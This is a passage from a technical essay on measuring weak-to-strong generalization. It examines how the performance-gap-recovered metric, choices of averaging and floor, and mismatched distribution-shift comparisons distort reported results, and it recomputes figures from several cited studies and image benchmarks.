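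Leaving such a cell blank is right, but any average then covers only the tasks on which the ceiling beat the supervisor. A paper should therefore state how many tasks it left out.

### A shift can widen the gap

When Jeon and colleagues shift the supervisor's task, they train the ceiling on gold labels from the new distribution, which the supervisor hasn't been trained on. The gap between the two models then reflects the difference in their training data as well as the difference in their abilities.

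The results on corrupted ImageNet photographs show how the denominator affects PGR. On clean photographs, the supervisor scored 56.26 per cent and the ceiling 64.00, a gap of 7.74 points. On photographs with altered contrast, the supervisor scored 9.18 and the ceiling 52.04, a gap of 42.86. PGR for naive training fell from 74.01 to 2.66 per cent. Multiplying each PGR by its gap shows that the student did gain less, about 1.1 points compared with 5.7 on clean photographs. But even if it had gained the full 5.7 points, the wider gap would have reduced PGR to about 13 per cent.

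On the Amazon reviews, raw gain and PGR point in opposite directions. These are the results for naive training with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student:

| Amazon reviews | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Raw gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 67.71 | 68.61 | 69.42 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 52.59 |
| Shifted | 66.34 | 67.69 | 70.78 | 1.35 | 4.44 | 30.35 |

Naive training did better on the shifted reviews by raw gain but much worse by PGR. Both results are correct, because the student gained more but also had far more left to gain. Jeon and colleagues note that it also had more fine-tuning examples in the shifted case. Anyone who claims that a method "degrades under shift" should specify whether raw gain or PGR fell.

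### Averaging the ratio

Evaluators can average PGR over several runs or datasets by calculating it for each and averaging the results, or by averaging the accuracies first and calculating it once. Suppose the ceiling is 90 per cent in two runs. In one, the supervisor scores 40 and the student 46, so PGR is 12 per cent. In the other, they score 50 and 48, so PGR is −5 per cent. The mean of the two PGRs is 3.5 per cent. Averaging the accuracies first gives 45 for the supervisor, 47 for the student and 90 for the ceiling, so PGR is 2 ÷ 45, or 4.4 per cent.

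The difference grows when the gaps are unequal, because the smallest gap can dominate an average of the ratios. The Qwen reward models that Le and colleagues trained with the confidence loss are an extreme case. Tested on familiar data from their six source datasets, they had PGRs of −65.9, 661.5, −39.1, 5.4, 1,537.5 and −30.7 per cent. The mean is 345 per cent and the median is −13 per cent, though Le and colleagues do not average these PGRs themselves. The mean raw gain is −0.05 points, so on average the students did no better than their supervisors. The median is the safer summary here, and Burns and colleagues used it for their language tasks.

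Jeon and colleagues report a PGR of 4.21 per cent for naive training on iWildCam, averaged over ten experiments. Their mean accuracies are 43.83 for the supervisor, 46.82 for the student and 94.76 for the ceiling, which give a PGR of 2.99 ÷ 50.93, or 5.87 per cent. The order of averaging seems at first to explain the discrepancy. Supervisor accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.63 points, so the mean of the per-run PGRs could well differ from the PGR calculated from mean accuracies.

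We can test this by solving the PGR formula for the supervisor's accuracy, which acts as the floor of the scale:

$$\text{floor}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{PGR}\times\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{PGR}}$$

On each dataset, the four methods that use a single supervisor all give almost exactly the same floor. (Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW satellite images from different periods.)

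| Dataset | Printed supervisor accuracy | Floor implied by the four PGRs |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.83 | 44.71 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.90 | 67.07 |
| FMoW | 26.18 | 26.10 |

The implied floor is the same for every method to within rounding, so the printed PGRs more likely use a single floor than average ten separate ratios. With averaged ratios, the implied floor should differ between methods, since it would depend on how each method's good and bad runs lined up with those of its supervisors. The single floor would be slightly different from the printed one, perhaps because it averages over a different selection of supervisors, but the printed numbers aren't enough to identify that selection. On iWildCam the two floors differ by less than a point, but naive training gained only about three points there, so PGR falls by more than a quarter.

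### Which accuracy counts as the floor

With several supervisors, a researcher has to choose a baseline for measuring the student's gain. Jeon and colleagues use the mean accuracy of the individual supervisors. Two other natural choices are the accuracy of the best single supervisor and the accuracy of the supervisors' combined vote.

A majority vote among supervisors can be much more accurate than the average supervisor. Suppose three supervisors each answer 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent errors. Their majority vote is then right 64.8 per cent of the time. If a student trained on the votes scores 66 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, PGR is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent, when measured from the supervisors' mean, but 1.2 ÷ 15.2, or 8 per cent, when measured from the vote. Combining the labels, which needs no strong model, accounts for 4.8 of the student's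 6 points of apparent gain. Real supervisors share many errors, especially when they differ only in their random seeds, so voting usually helps less than this. Still, measuring from the mean favours ensemble methods over single-supervisor methods, because it counts any gain from voting as part of the student's improvement.

The choice can also reorder two ensemble methods. On FMoW, co-supervised learning was less accurate than RAVEN with three supervisors but had the higher PGR:

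| Method on FMoW | Student's accuracy | Printed PGR | Implied floor | PGR from a floor of 26.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-supervised learning | 28.70 | 13.24 | 23.97 | 7.5 |
| RAVEN, three supervisors | 29.46 | 10.06 | 26.08 | 9.8 |

Different floors explain the reversal. The implied floor for co-supervised learning is 2.1 points lower, and RAVEN is ahead again when the same floor is used for both methods. A different ceiling could in principle also reverse the order, but it would have to be about 45 per cent instead of 59.72, and the ceiling's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The design also gives reason to expect a low floor. Jeon and colleagues trained the specialists for co-supervised learning on subsets of the time periods, so an average specialist may well be less accurate on new images than a supervisor trained on all the periods.

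This also affects the overall ranking. Averaged over the three image datasets, co-supervised learning has a higher printed PGR than the uniform ensemble, 12.47 per cent against 10.39. Recalculating both from the printed supervisor accuracies reverses the order, giving 9.8 per cent for co-supervised learning and 10.7 for the ensemble. The ensemble also has a slightly higher mean accuracy, 49.70 per cent against 49.51.

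A method can also have a lower PGR because its own floor is higher. In another Camelyon17 experiment, with supervisors of three different architectures, co-supervised learning was more accurate than the Bayesian ensemble (63.80 per cent against 63.40) but had a lower PGR (−2.7 against 9.2). The floors implied by these figures are 64.7 per cent for co-supervised learning and 59.9 for the ensemble.

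A separate floor for each method is legitimate for measuring how far a student improves on the labels it was given. It is the wrong choice for deciding which method produces the best student, because worse supervisors can then raise a method's score.

### Reading a 55 per cent improvement

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves on the uniform ensemble by 55 per cent in PGR and 3.7 per cent in accuracy on the image datasets. Both figures are relative gains. PGR rose from 10.39 to 16.09 per cent, a gain of 5.70 percentage points, or 55 per cent of the ensemble's PGR. Mean accuracy rose from 49.70 to 51.54 per cent, a gain of 1.84 percentage points, or 3.7 per cent of the ensemble's accuracy.

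The 51.54 also appears to be a mistake. RAVEN's accuracies on the three datasets are 52.79, 73.67 and 29.46, which average 51.97, the figure given in other tables in the same paper. The mean PGR has a similar problem. The three values in the main table average 15.92, and the printed 16.09 requires a Camelyon17 value of 21.95, which a later table gives, instead of 21.46. These corrections lower the 55 per cent only slightly, to 53 per cent with the main table's values, or 54 if both methods are measured from the printed supervisor accuracies.

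| Mean over three image datasets | Uniform ensemble | RAVEN | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recomputed | 49.70 | 51.97 | 2.27 points | 4.6% |
| Raw gain, recomputed | 4.06 | 6.34 | 2.27 points | 56% |
| PGR, as printed | 10.39 | 16.09 | 5.70 points | 55% |

(The differences are calculated before rounding.)

The relative increases in raw gain and in PGR are almost identical for a reason. If two methods share a floor and a ceiling, dividing one PGR by the other cancels the gap:

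$$\frac{\text{PGR}_A}{\text{PGR}_B}=\frac{\text{student}_A-\text{floor}}{\text{student}_B-\text{floor}}$$

A percentage improvement in PGR no longer allows for task difficulty, which was the reason for using PGR, and it depends heavily on how little the baseline gained. On FMoW, the uniform ensemble gained so little that RAVEN's extra 1.92 points amount to a 133 per cent improvement in PGR, while on Camelyon17 an extra 1.49 points amount to 25 per cent. Compared with naive training, whose mean PGR was 1.80, the same RAVEN result would be an improvement of almost 800 per cent.

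A larger percentage improvement in PGR can accompany a smaller improvement in accuracy. With supervisors of different architectures, Jeon and colleagues report an 81 per cent improvement in PGR over the Bayesian ensemble, where mean accuracy differed by 1.80 points. On text classification they report a 57 per cent improvement. That figure matches the printed results if RAVEN is compared with the best other method on each of five model and dataset pairings, where RAVEN's accuracy was 0.16 to 2.36 points higher.

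Relative improvements can also be averaged in two ways. The paper's 32.8 per cent for preference alignment is the mean of two improvements, 45.0 and 20.5 per cent. Averaging the three image improvements the same way would have given 75 per cent instead of 55.

On images, RAVEN's gain over its supervisors was about 1.5 times the uniform ensemble's. Its students were about two percentage points more accurate than the ensemble's, and both methods recovered less than a fifth of the performance gap.

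### The numbers to print beside PGR

The most important figures to report with each PGR are the three accuracies used to calculate it, because they let readers work out the raw gain and the gap and see when the gap is tiny or negative. Each accuracy needs a measure of its variation between runs, since a PGR is uninterpretable when the gap is smaller than the noise. For ensemble methods, researchers should report the accuracy of the combined vote alongside the supervisors' mean accuracy. When they report an average, they should specify whether they calculated PGR before or after averaging and how many cases they left out. Differences between two methods are clearer in accuracy points than in PGR.

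A developer cannot tell from these numbers whether weak labels were worth using. The ceiling doesn't help either, because it requires gold labels for the fine-tuning data, which the developer doesn't have. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned directly on the gold labels that trained the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the student 70. If the strong model reaches 74 from the supervisor's gold labels alone, the developer would have done better to skip the weak supervisor. The comparison matters less when the supervisor stands in for human experts, whose knowledge doesn't come from a gold-labelled dataset that could be used to train the strong model.

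## Separating in-distribution gains from robustness

To learn whether a method holds up under a distribution shift, an evaluator needs to test it both with and without the shift. Both tests should use the same models, task, number of examples and tuning procedure, so that any difference in the results can only come from the shift.

### Matching the arms

The hospital with unlabelled scans from a new machine could train one supervisor on scans from the old machine and another on an equal number from the new one. Both supervisors would then label the same set of scans from the new machine, and both students would be evaluated on the same test set. The ceiling would also be the same, so any difference between the students would have to come from their labels.

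A supervisor trained on old-machine scans makes more errors on new scans, and those errors may also be more systematic, which makes them easier for a student to learn. A third arm could separate these effects by training a supervisor on new scans and stopping early, when it matches the old-machine supervisor's accuracy. If the student still did worse with the old-machine supervisor, the kind of error would matter as well as the number.

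Jeon and colleagues did not match the two conditions in their main image experiment. They used ImageNet to measure performance without a shift, and iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW to measure performance under one. PGR for naive training was 61 per cent on ImageNet and 4, 2 and −1 per cent on the other three. The supervisor and student architectures were the same throughout, but the tasks were very different. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 182 for iWildCam, 2 for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW. The ImageNet supervisors also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and Jeon and colleagues describe no such head start for the other datasets. The shift may well cause most of the drop in PGR, but this comparison can't show how much.

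All three shifted datasets come with validation images that resemble the training images, from 7,314 for iWildCam to 33,560 for Camelyon17. Using these as the arm without a shift would have given a closer match. The team's smaller experiment with clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs is matched in this way. The mismatch does not affect the ranking of methods within an arm, because all methods in an arm use the same data.

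The text arms are better matched because both use Amazon reviews, but the shifted arm has more fine-tuning examples, which Jeon and colleagues say contributes to its higher PGR. RAVEN's PGR rose from 44 per cent on in-distribution reviews to 75 on shifted ones with Llama models, and from 72 to 86 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. This is probably because the extra weak labels outweighed the harm from the shift, not because the shift itself helped. Measuring by how much they outweighed it would require cutting the larger arm to the size of the smaller one.

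In the preference experiment, the shifted arm had three times as many fine-tuning examples. The score was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the same model's answer before training. Both arms have a weak win rate of 59.82 per cent and a ceiling of 66.98 per cent, even though the weak models trained on helpfulness data in one arm and harmlessness data in the other, and the ceilings should have had different amounts of data. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal on both figures, so both arms probably used the same weak and ceiling models. If so, the PGR of at least one arm is measured against models that were not part of it.

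### Six preference datasets tested on one another

Le and colleagues avoid most of these problems by testing each reward model on the dataset it was trained on and on others. They use three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and evaluate each model on the test sets of all three datasets in its category.

| Dataset | Category | Student's training pairs | Mean prompt length | Mean length of preferred answer |
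|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | 57,698 | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | 8,854 | 565 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | 26,874 | 182 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | 21,127 | 149 | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 13,437 | 61 | 82 |
| RAIL | Harmless | 3,931 | 137 | 47 |

(Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.)

The supervisor and the student each train on half of a dataset's training pairs. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervises an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervises an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each family has six sources, and each source has two unfamiliar targets, which makes 24 transfers in total. Le and colleagues ran each training condition with three random seeds.

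The familiar and unfamiliar arms match well on average. The same trained student produces both scores, so its training can't differ between them. Each of the six test sets also counts equally in both averages, so harder tests can't explain why the unfamiliar average is lower. Individual transfers are less comparable because a student trained on Anthropic Helpful saw more than six times as many pairs as one trained on HelpSteer3.

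The distribution shift combines several changes at once. Anthropic's labels are human choices between two answers, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback derives its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of the differences between their datasets causes a failure.

### Three measures of transfer

Let A<sub>w</sub>(S, T) be the accuracy on dataset T of a supervisor trained on dataset S, and let A<sub>m</sub>(S, T) be its student's accuracy on T. The raw gain that Le and colleagues report on the source dataset's test set is A<sub>m</sub>(S, S) − A<sub>w</sub>(S, S).

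The absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset:

$$\text{absolute out-of-distribution gain}=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T)$$

The net transfer score subtracts from it any loss on the source:

$$\text{net transfer score}=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T)-\max\bigl(0,\;A_w(S,S)-A_m(S,S)\bigr)$$

SEAM, one of the methods in the study, shows why the team wanted the third measure. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons for and against each answer, based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source, the SEAM student scored 62.91 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, where its supervisor scored 52.96. That is a gain of 9.95 points. On HelpSteer3 itself, the student scored 58.36 and the supervisor 74.03, a loss of 15.67 points. The net transfer score is therefore

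$$9.95-15.67=-5.72$$

In the net transfer score, a one-point loss on the source cancels a one-point gain on the target, and gains on the source don't count. That weighting doesn't suit a developer who needs a model only for requests like those in Anthropic Helpful. SEAM is the better choice for that developer, because naive training scored only 54.42 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, despite its net transfer score of 1.46.

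Both transfer measures also depend on how well the supervisor does on the target. SEAM's student trained on UltraFeedback scored 62.31 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, almost the same as the one trained on HelpSteer3. Its supervisor scored 62.14 per cent, so the student's gain was only 0.17 points.

| Source of the Llama models tested on Anthropic Helpful | Supervisor | SEAM student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
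| HelpSteer3 | 52.96 | 62.91 | 9.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.14 | 62.31 | 0.17 |

The first supervisor was close to guessing, which inflated its student's gain. The measures are still fair for ranking methods on a single transfer, where all students share one supervisor. Comparisons between transfers need to report the target accuracies as well.

### Gains persist but rankings change

Despite the title of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the gains over the supervisor mostly persisted out of distribution. Naive students beat their supervisors by an average of 1.20 points on familiar data and 2.43 on unfamiliar data. They were ahead in 22 of the 24 transfers, level in one and 0.04 points behind in the other. These averages and those in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

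| Mean accuracy | Own dataset | Other datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 78.04 | 71.43 | −6.60 |
| Naive training | 79.23 | 73.87 | −5.37 |
| Confidence loss | 78.69 | 73.97 | −4.72 |
| SEAM | 71.52 | 72.19 | +0.68 |
| ANCHOR | 80.35 | 74.79 | −5.56 |
| Strong ceiling trained on the source | 80.24 | 75.02 | −5.22 |

(Changes are calculated before rounding. ANCHOR is the method that Le and colleagues propose.)

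All models except SEAM's students, even the models trained on gold labels, lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, which Le and colleagues use as their opening example of hidden failure, the naive Llama student fell from 75.74 to 54.42 per cent, but its supervisor also fell from 74.03 to 52.96 and the ceiling from 79.34 to 60.98. Always choosing the longer answer would score about 59 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, higher than both the supervisor and the naive student.

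Performance on the source dataset was a poor guide to which method would do better on the target. Between naive training and the confidence loss, the method that did better on the source also did better on the target in 13 of the 24 transfers, and the order reversed in the other 11. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, for instance, the confidence loss was 3.83 points worse than naive training on the source but 6.60 points better on Anthropic Helpful. Many of the reversals involve source differences of less than a point, which random variation between seeds could produce. Among the eight transfers with source differences above one point, the order held in five.

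### ANCHOR and simpler ways to limit change

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels moves the student's internal representations towards the peculiarities of the source dataset. Their method, Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR), compares the student with a frozen copy of the pretrained model while it trains. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two models' hidden states, the vectors that a network computes for each token:

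$$\text{loss}=\text{weak-label loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{mean squared distance between hidden states}$$

The distance is computed only on the answer tokens in the final layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team tried three values of λ, and the smallest, 0.0001, did best or tied for best in every comparison. Since they tried nothing smaller, an even weaker penalty might do better.

Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. By a count of their main table, these are 10 of 12 for raw gain, 13 of 24 for absolute out-of-distribution gain and 18 of 24 for net transfer score. The last two measures overlap heavily. ANCHOR's scores on them are always identical because it never fell below its supervisor on the source, while its rivals often lose points on net transfer score. In the appendix, which compares the methods by accuracy alone, ANCHOR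 leads in 11 of the 24 transfers. The main table and the appendix also differ in a few cells. For Llama models going from RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF, ANCHOR's gain is 2.37 points in one and 1.72 in the other, and naive training's gain of 2.04 falls between them.

On average, ANCHOR was 1.12 points better than naive training on familiar data and 0.92 points better on unfamiliar data. These similar gains don't suggest that it makes students less sensitive to a shift. The team also trained a linear classifier on the models' frozen hidden states, using gold HelpSteer3 labels. With ANCHOR's representations, the classifier was 4.12 points more accurate on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. The gain on HelpSteer3, the source dataset, was again about as large as the larger of the two transfer gains.

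Any method that keeps the student close to its pretrained state might have the same effect, so the team tested several simpler ones with Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

| Method | Raw gain on HelpSteer3 | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
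| Smaller LoRA rank | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Weight interpolation takes a model part of the way back to its pretrained weights after training. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on the source's validation data. All the models in the study train through LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Lowering the correction's rank from 16 to 8 limits its complexity. L2-SP penalises distance from the pretrained weights, while ANCHOR penalises distance from the pretrained model's hidden states.

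All four controls transferred better than naive training. L2-SP beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but trailed it by 4 points on Anthropic Helpful. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how much training changes the model. If ANCHOR had been compared only with naive training, all of the benefit would have appeared to come from its particular penalty.

For Qwen, with HelpSteer3 again as the source, early stopping and the lower rank left the student below both its supervisor and the naive student on all three datasets. The team reports L2-SP, the strongest control, only for Llama. ANCHOR gained 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 on UltraFeedback but lost 2.61 on Anthropic Helpful, where naive training lost 0.04. Changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix this loss. Gold HelpSteer3 labels would not have fixed it either, since the ceiling also scored below the supervisor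 on that transfer.

Le and colleagues note that accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict how well a reward model works when it trains or steers another model. As a first test, they had Llama reward models choose among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. ANCHOR picked the best answer more often than naive training did, by 1.92 points when trained on UltraFeedback and by 3.69 and 1.06 points when trained on the other two datasets. They have not yet used these reward models to train a language model, nor tried larger students. ANCHOR lengthened training by about 14 per cent in the run they timed.

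### How much of the loss comes from weak labels

To separate the cost of weak labels from the cost of moving to a new dataset, Le and colleagues use two reference models, both the same size as the student. One trains on gold labels from the target dataset and the other on gold labels from the source. If m<sup>gold</sup> denotes a gold-trained model and m<sup>weak</sup> the student, with the training dataset as subscript, the shortfall on target T divides as follows:

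$$A(m^{\text{gold}}_T)-A(m^{\text{weak}}_S)=\underbrace{A(m^{\text{gold}}_T)-A(m^{\text{gold}}_S)}_{\text{change of dataset}}+\underbrace{A(m^{\text{gold}}_S)-A(m^{\text{weak}}_S)}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

For naive training, the averages over the 24 transfers are

$$6.37=5.22+1.15$$

The student is 6.37 points less accurate than a model trained on the target's gold labels. A model trained on the source's gold labels is 5.22 points less accurate than that target-trained model, so the weak labels account for only the remaining 1.15 points. The 6.37-point gap is relevant to a developer deciding whether to collect gold labels for the new kind of request, and the 1.15-point gap is relevant to one deciding whether to replace the existing data's weak labels with gold ones.

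On familiar data, the naive student was 1.01 points behind the ceiling. Weak labels therefore lowered performance about as much without the shift as with it. By this measure, the main problem in the study is transfer between preference datasets, which also affects gold-trained reward models.

The shortfall averages 1.15 points but varies widely across the 24 transfers. In nine of them, the naive student beat the model trained on the source's gold labels. The four transfers out of HelpSteer3 account for more than half of the total shortfall, including 6.56 points with Llama on Anthropic Helpful.

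Le and colleagues specify which dataset each reference model trained on, but not whether it used the student's half of the training data, the supervisor's half or both. The second term measures label quality alone only if the reference models trained on just the student's half. If the gold-trained models had both halves, the 1.15 points would include the benefit of training on twice as much data.

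### Checking gains against a baseline trend

In ordinary supervised learning, models that do better in distribution usually do better out of distribution too, so a new method can raise out-of-distribution accuracy just by being better overall. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, effective robustness, that accounts for this. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the measure to language models and explains that it removes in-distribution performance as a confounder.

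The evaluator first tests many ordinary models on a familiar and an unfamiliar test set and fits a trend, β, which predicts the second accuracy from the first. Effective robustness is the distance of a model f above this trend. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) writes it as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\bigr)$$

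Suppose each extra point on familiar data usually brings 0.8 points on unfamiliar data, and a naive student that scores 80 per cent on familiar data and 60 on unfamiliar data lies exactly on this trend. A new method that scores 85 and 64 has improved by as much as the trend predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. If it scored 85 and 67, its effective robustness would be 3 points.

Neither Jeon and colleagues nor Le and colleagues estimate such a trend. The averages in the preference study allow a crude version, in which the baseline is a straight line through the supervisor and ceiling models. On this line, each extra point of accuracy on familiar data corresponds to 1.63 points on unfamiliar data.

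| Method | Gain on own dataset | Gain predicted on others | Actual gain on others | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.20 | 1.95 | 2.43 | +0.49 |
| Confidence loss | 0.65 | 1.06 | 2.53 | +1.48 |
| SEAM | −6.52 | −10.61 | 0.76 | +11.36 |
| ANCHOR | 2.32 | 3.77 | 3.36 | −0.42 |

ANCHOR's students were the most accurate of the four on unfamiliar data, but no more accurate than their performance on familiar data would suggest. The baseline is a line through only two points, so the small distances from it don't mean much. A proper baseline would include naive students with different supervisors and training lengths, and would need a separate fit for each transfer.

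SEAM has by far the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar data. It is far above the line because its accuracy on familiar data is so low, and at that accuracy the line is extrapolated well beyond the models used to fit it. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* warns that a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy on unfamiliar data, so evaluations should report both together.

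Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found linear trends between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for many models and natural shifts, but they stress that not every shift produces one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that label noise, together with irrelevant features of the data, can reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This matters for weak-to-strong training because weak labels are noisy, so a trend fitted to models trained on gold labels may not apply to students trained on weak ones.

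A fair comparison also requires "familiar data" to mean the same thing for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) re-examines the seemingly exceptional robustness of CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and captions from the web. When the comparison uses several familiar test sets to reflect the models' different training data, CLIP without fine-tuning shows no effective robustness gain. A weak supervisor and a strong student often have different pretraining data too, so a test set may be more familiar to one than to the other.

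*Models Out of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and Diffenderfer, 2022) describes models well above the trend as "exceptionally rare", though some CLIP models are among them. A weak-to-strong method would therefore deserve attention if it were clearly above a well-fitted trend, but doing better on unfamiliar data is unremarkable by itself.

The check requires gold labels for the unfamiliar test set. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, for example from its confidence, cannot yet replace these labels. Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets and found that most do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

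### One shift at several strengths

Even a matched test with a good baseline covers only one strength of shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested how far such a result extends to other strengths. They added ten increasing levels of random noise to images of handwritten digits, then trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy images with more than 20 algorithms. The table shows three of these algorithms, using the models from each that did best at level 4.

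| Accuracy of the small network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |

CAD and Mixup, two methods meant to help models generalize to new domains, perform almost equally at level 4, and a test at that level alone would have slightly favoured CAD. But Mixup leads by more than 5 points at level 5 and by more than 10 at level 6. Larger networks performed better overall but showed the same brittleness.

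Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled moderate noise well. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits, networks trained on strongly rotated examples could do worse at small rotations than networks trained only on upright digits. In tests with photographs darkened to imitate low light, adding the darkest images to the training data lowered accuracy even on photographs with normal lighting.

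Pretraining, which weak-to-strong methods rely on, gave little protection against an unusual shift. Li and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's fixed features, which is also how Jeon and colleagues train their image students. On clean digits, this classifier was as accurate as a network trained from scratch, but at the first level of noise it was more than 40 points behind in one of the two architectures tested. Li and colleagues suggest that such noise is rare in CLIP's training data.

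In a weak-to-strong experiment, noise levels or group shares could provide a scale for the strength of the distribution shift, whether the unfamiliar data is given to the supervisor or the student. The preference datasets have no such order, and mixing two of them in the test set would not create one, because accuracy on the mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. Mixing them in the supervisor's training data is more informative. Supervisors trained with 0, 10 and 50 per cent of their examples from the new dataset would make different errors, and the students' results would show how much of the new data a supervisor needs before its labels become useful.

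## Image benchmarks and what they have shown

Weak-to-strong experiments on images rely mainly on six benchmarks. ImageNet-C contains artificial shifts such as added noise, while iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW contain natural ones such as a change of hospital. Nothing shifts in ImageNet, and DomainNet involves a shift only if researchers train on one of its six image styles and test on another. (Waterbirds and similar datasets change the mix of groups instead.)

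| Benchmark | Images | Labels | What shifts | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects | 1,000 categories | Nothing | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other damage | The same 1,000 categories | Image quality | Mean corruption error |
| iWildCam | Photographs from automatic wildlife cameras | 182 animal species | Camera location | Macro F1 |
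| Camelyon17 | Small patches of tissue slides | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | Average accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 62 kinds of land use | Year, and the mix of world regions | Worst-region accuracy |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 categories | Image style, if training and test styles differ | Accuracy |

### ImageNet as the test without a shift

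Later papers build on an ImageNet experiment by Burns and colleagues. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network already trained on ImageNet. The students were two DINO models, which had learned general visual features from images without labels. Burns and colleagues kept these features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They tested the students on another 10,000 photographs from the same set.

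AlexNet, the weak supervisor, scored 56.6 per cent. When trained on AlexNet's labels, the smaller student, a ResNet-50, reached 60.7 per cent, and the larger one, a ViT-B/8, reached 64.2 per cent. When trained on gold labels, they reached 63.7 and 74.9 per cent respectively. The larger student therefore gained more accuracy over AlexNet but had a lower PGR, 41.5 per cent compared with 57.8 per cent for the smaller student.

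Jeon and colleagues later repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ViT-B/8. They produced several supervisors instead of one by giving AlexNet a new final layer and retraining it with different random seeds. These supervisors were slightly worse than the original, at 54.90 per cent, but the naive student was better, at 66.83 per cent.

The two versions of naive training therefore differ by 2.6 points, more than the 1.8 points that separate naive training from the best method in Jeon and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. One known difference is the length of training. Burns and colleagues gave the larger student five passes through its data, while Jeon and colleagues chose the number by a search on validation data. So an ImageNet score from one paper is a poor baseline for a method in another, even when the models have the same names.

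ImageNet's validation photographs resemble the ones AlexNet trained on, so ImageNet can measure only how well methods correct mistakes caused by a supervisor's limited ability.

### Natural shifts in iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW

The three benchmarks with natural shifts come from *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). The team worked with experts in each field to choose shifts that arise in practice, such as moving a tumour detector to a new hospital. They included only shifts that clearly lower the performance of ordinary models, which ruled out several datasets. Results on these benchmarks therefore show how well methods perform under harmful shifts, but can't be used to estimate how often shifts are harmful.

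The test images in iWildCam come from cameras, and those in Camelyon17 from hospitals, that are absent from the training data. In FMoW, the test images come from later years than the training images and cover the same world regions in different proportions.

Each dataset has an official training set, a validation set and a test set, and all three come from different places or periods. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2023 paper that follows the official splits, lists their sizes:

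| Dataset | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 129,809 photographs, 243 cameras | 14,961 photographs, 32 cameras | 42,791 photographs, 48 cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 34,904 patches, 1 hospital | 85,054 patches, 1 hospital |
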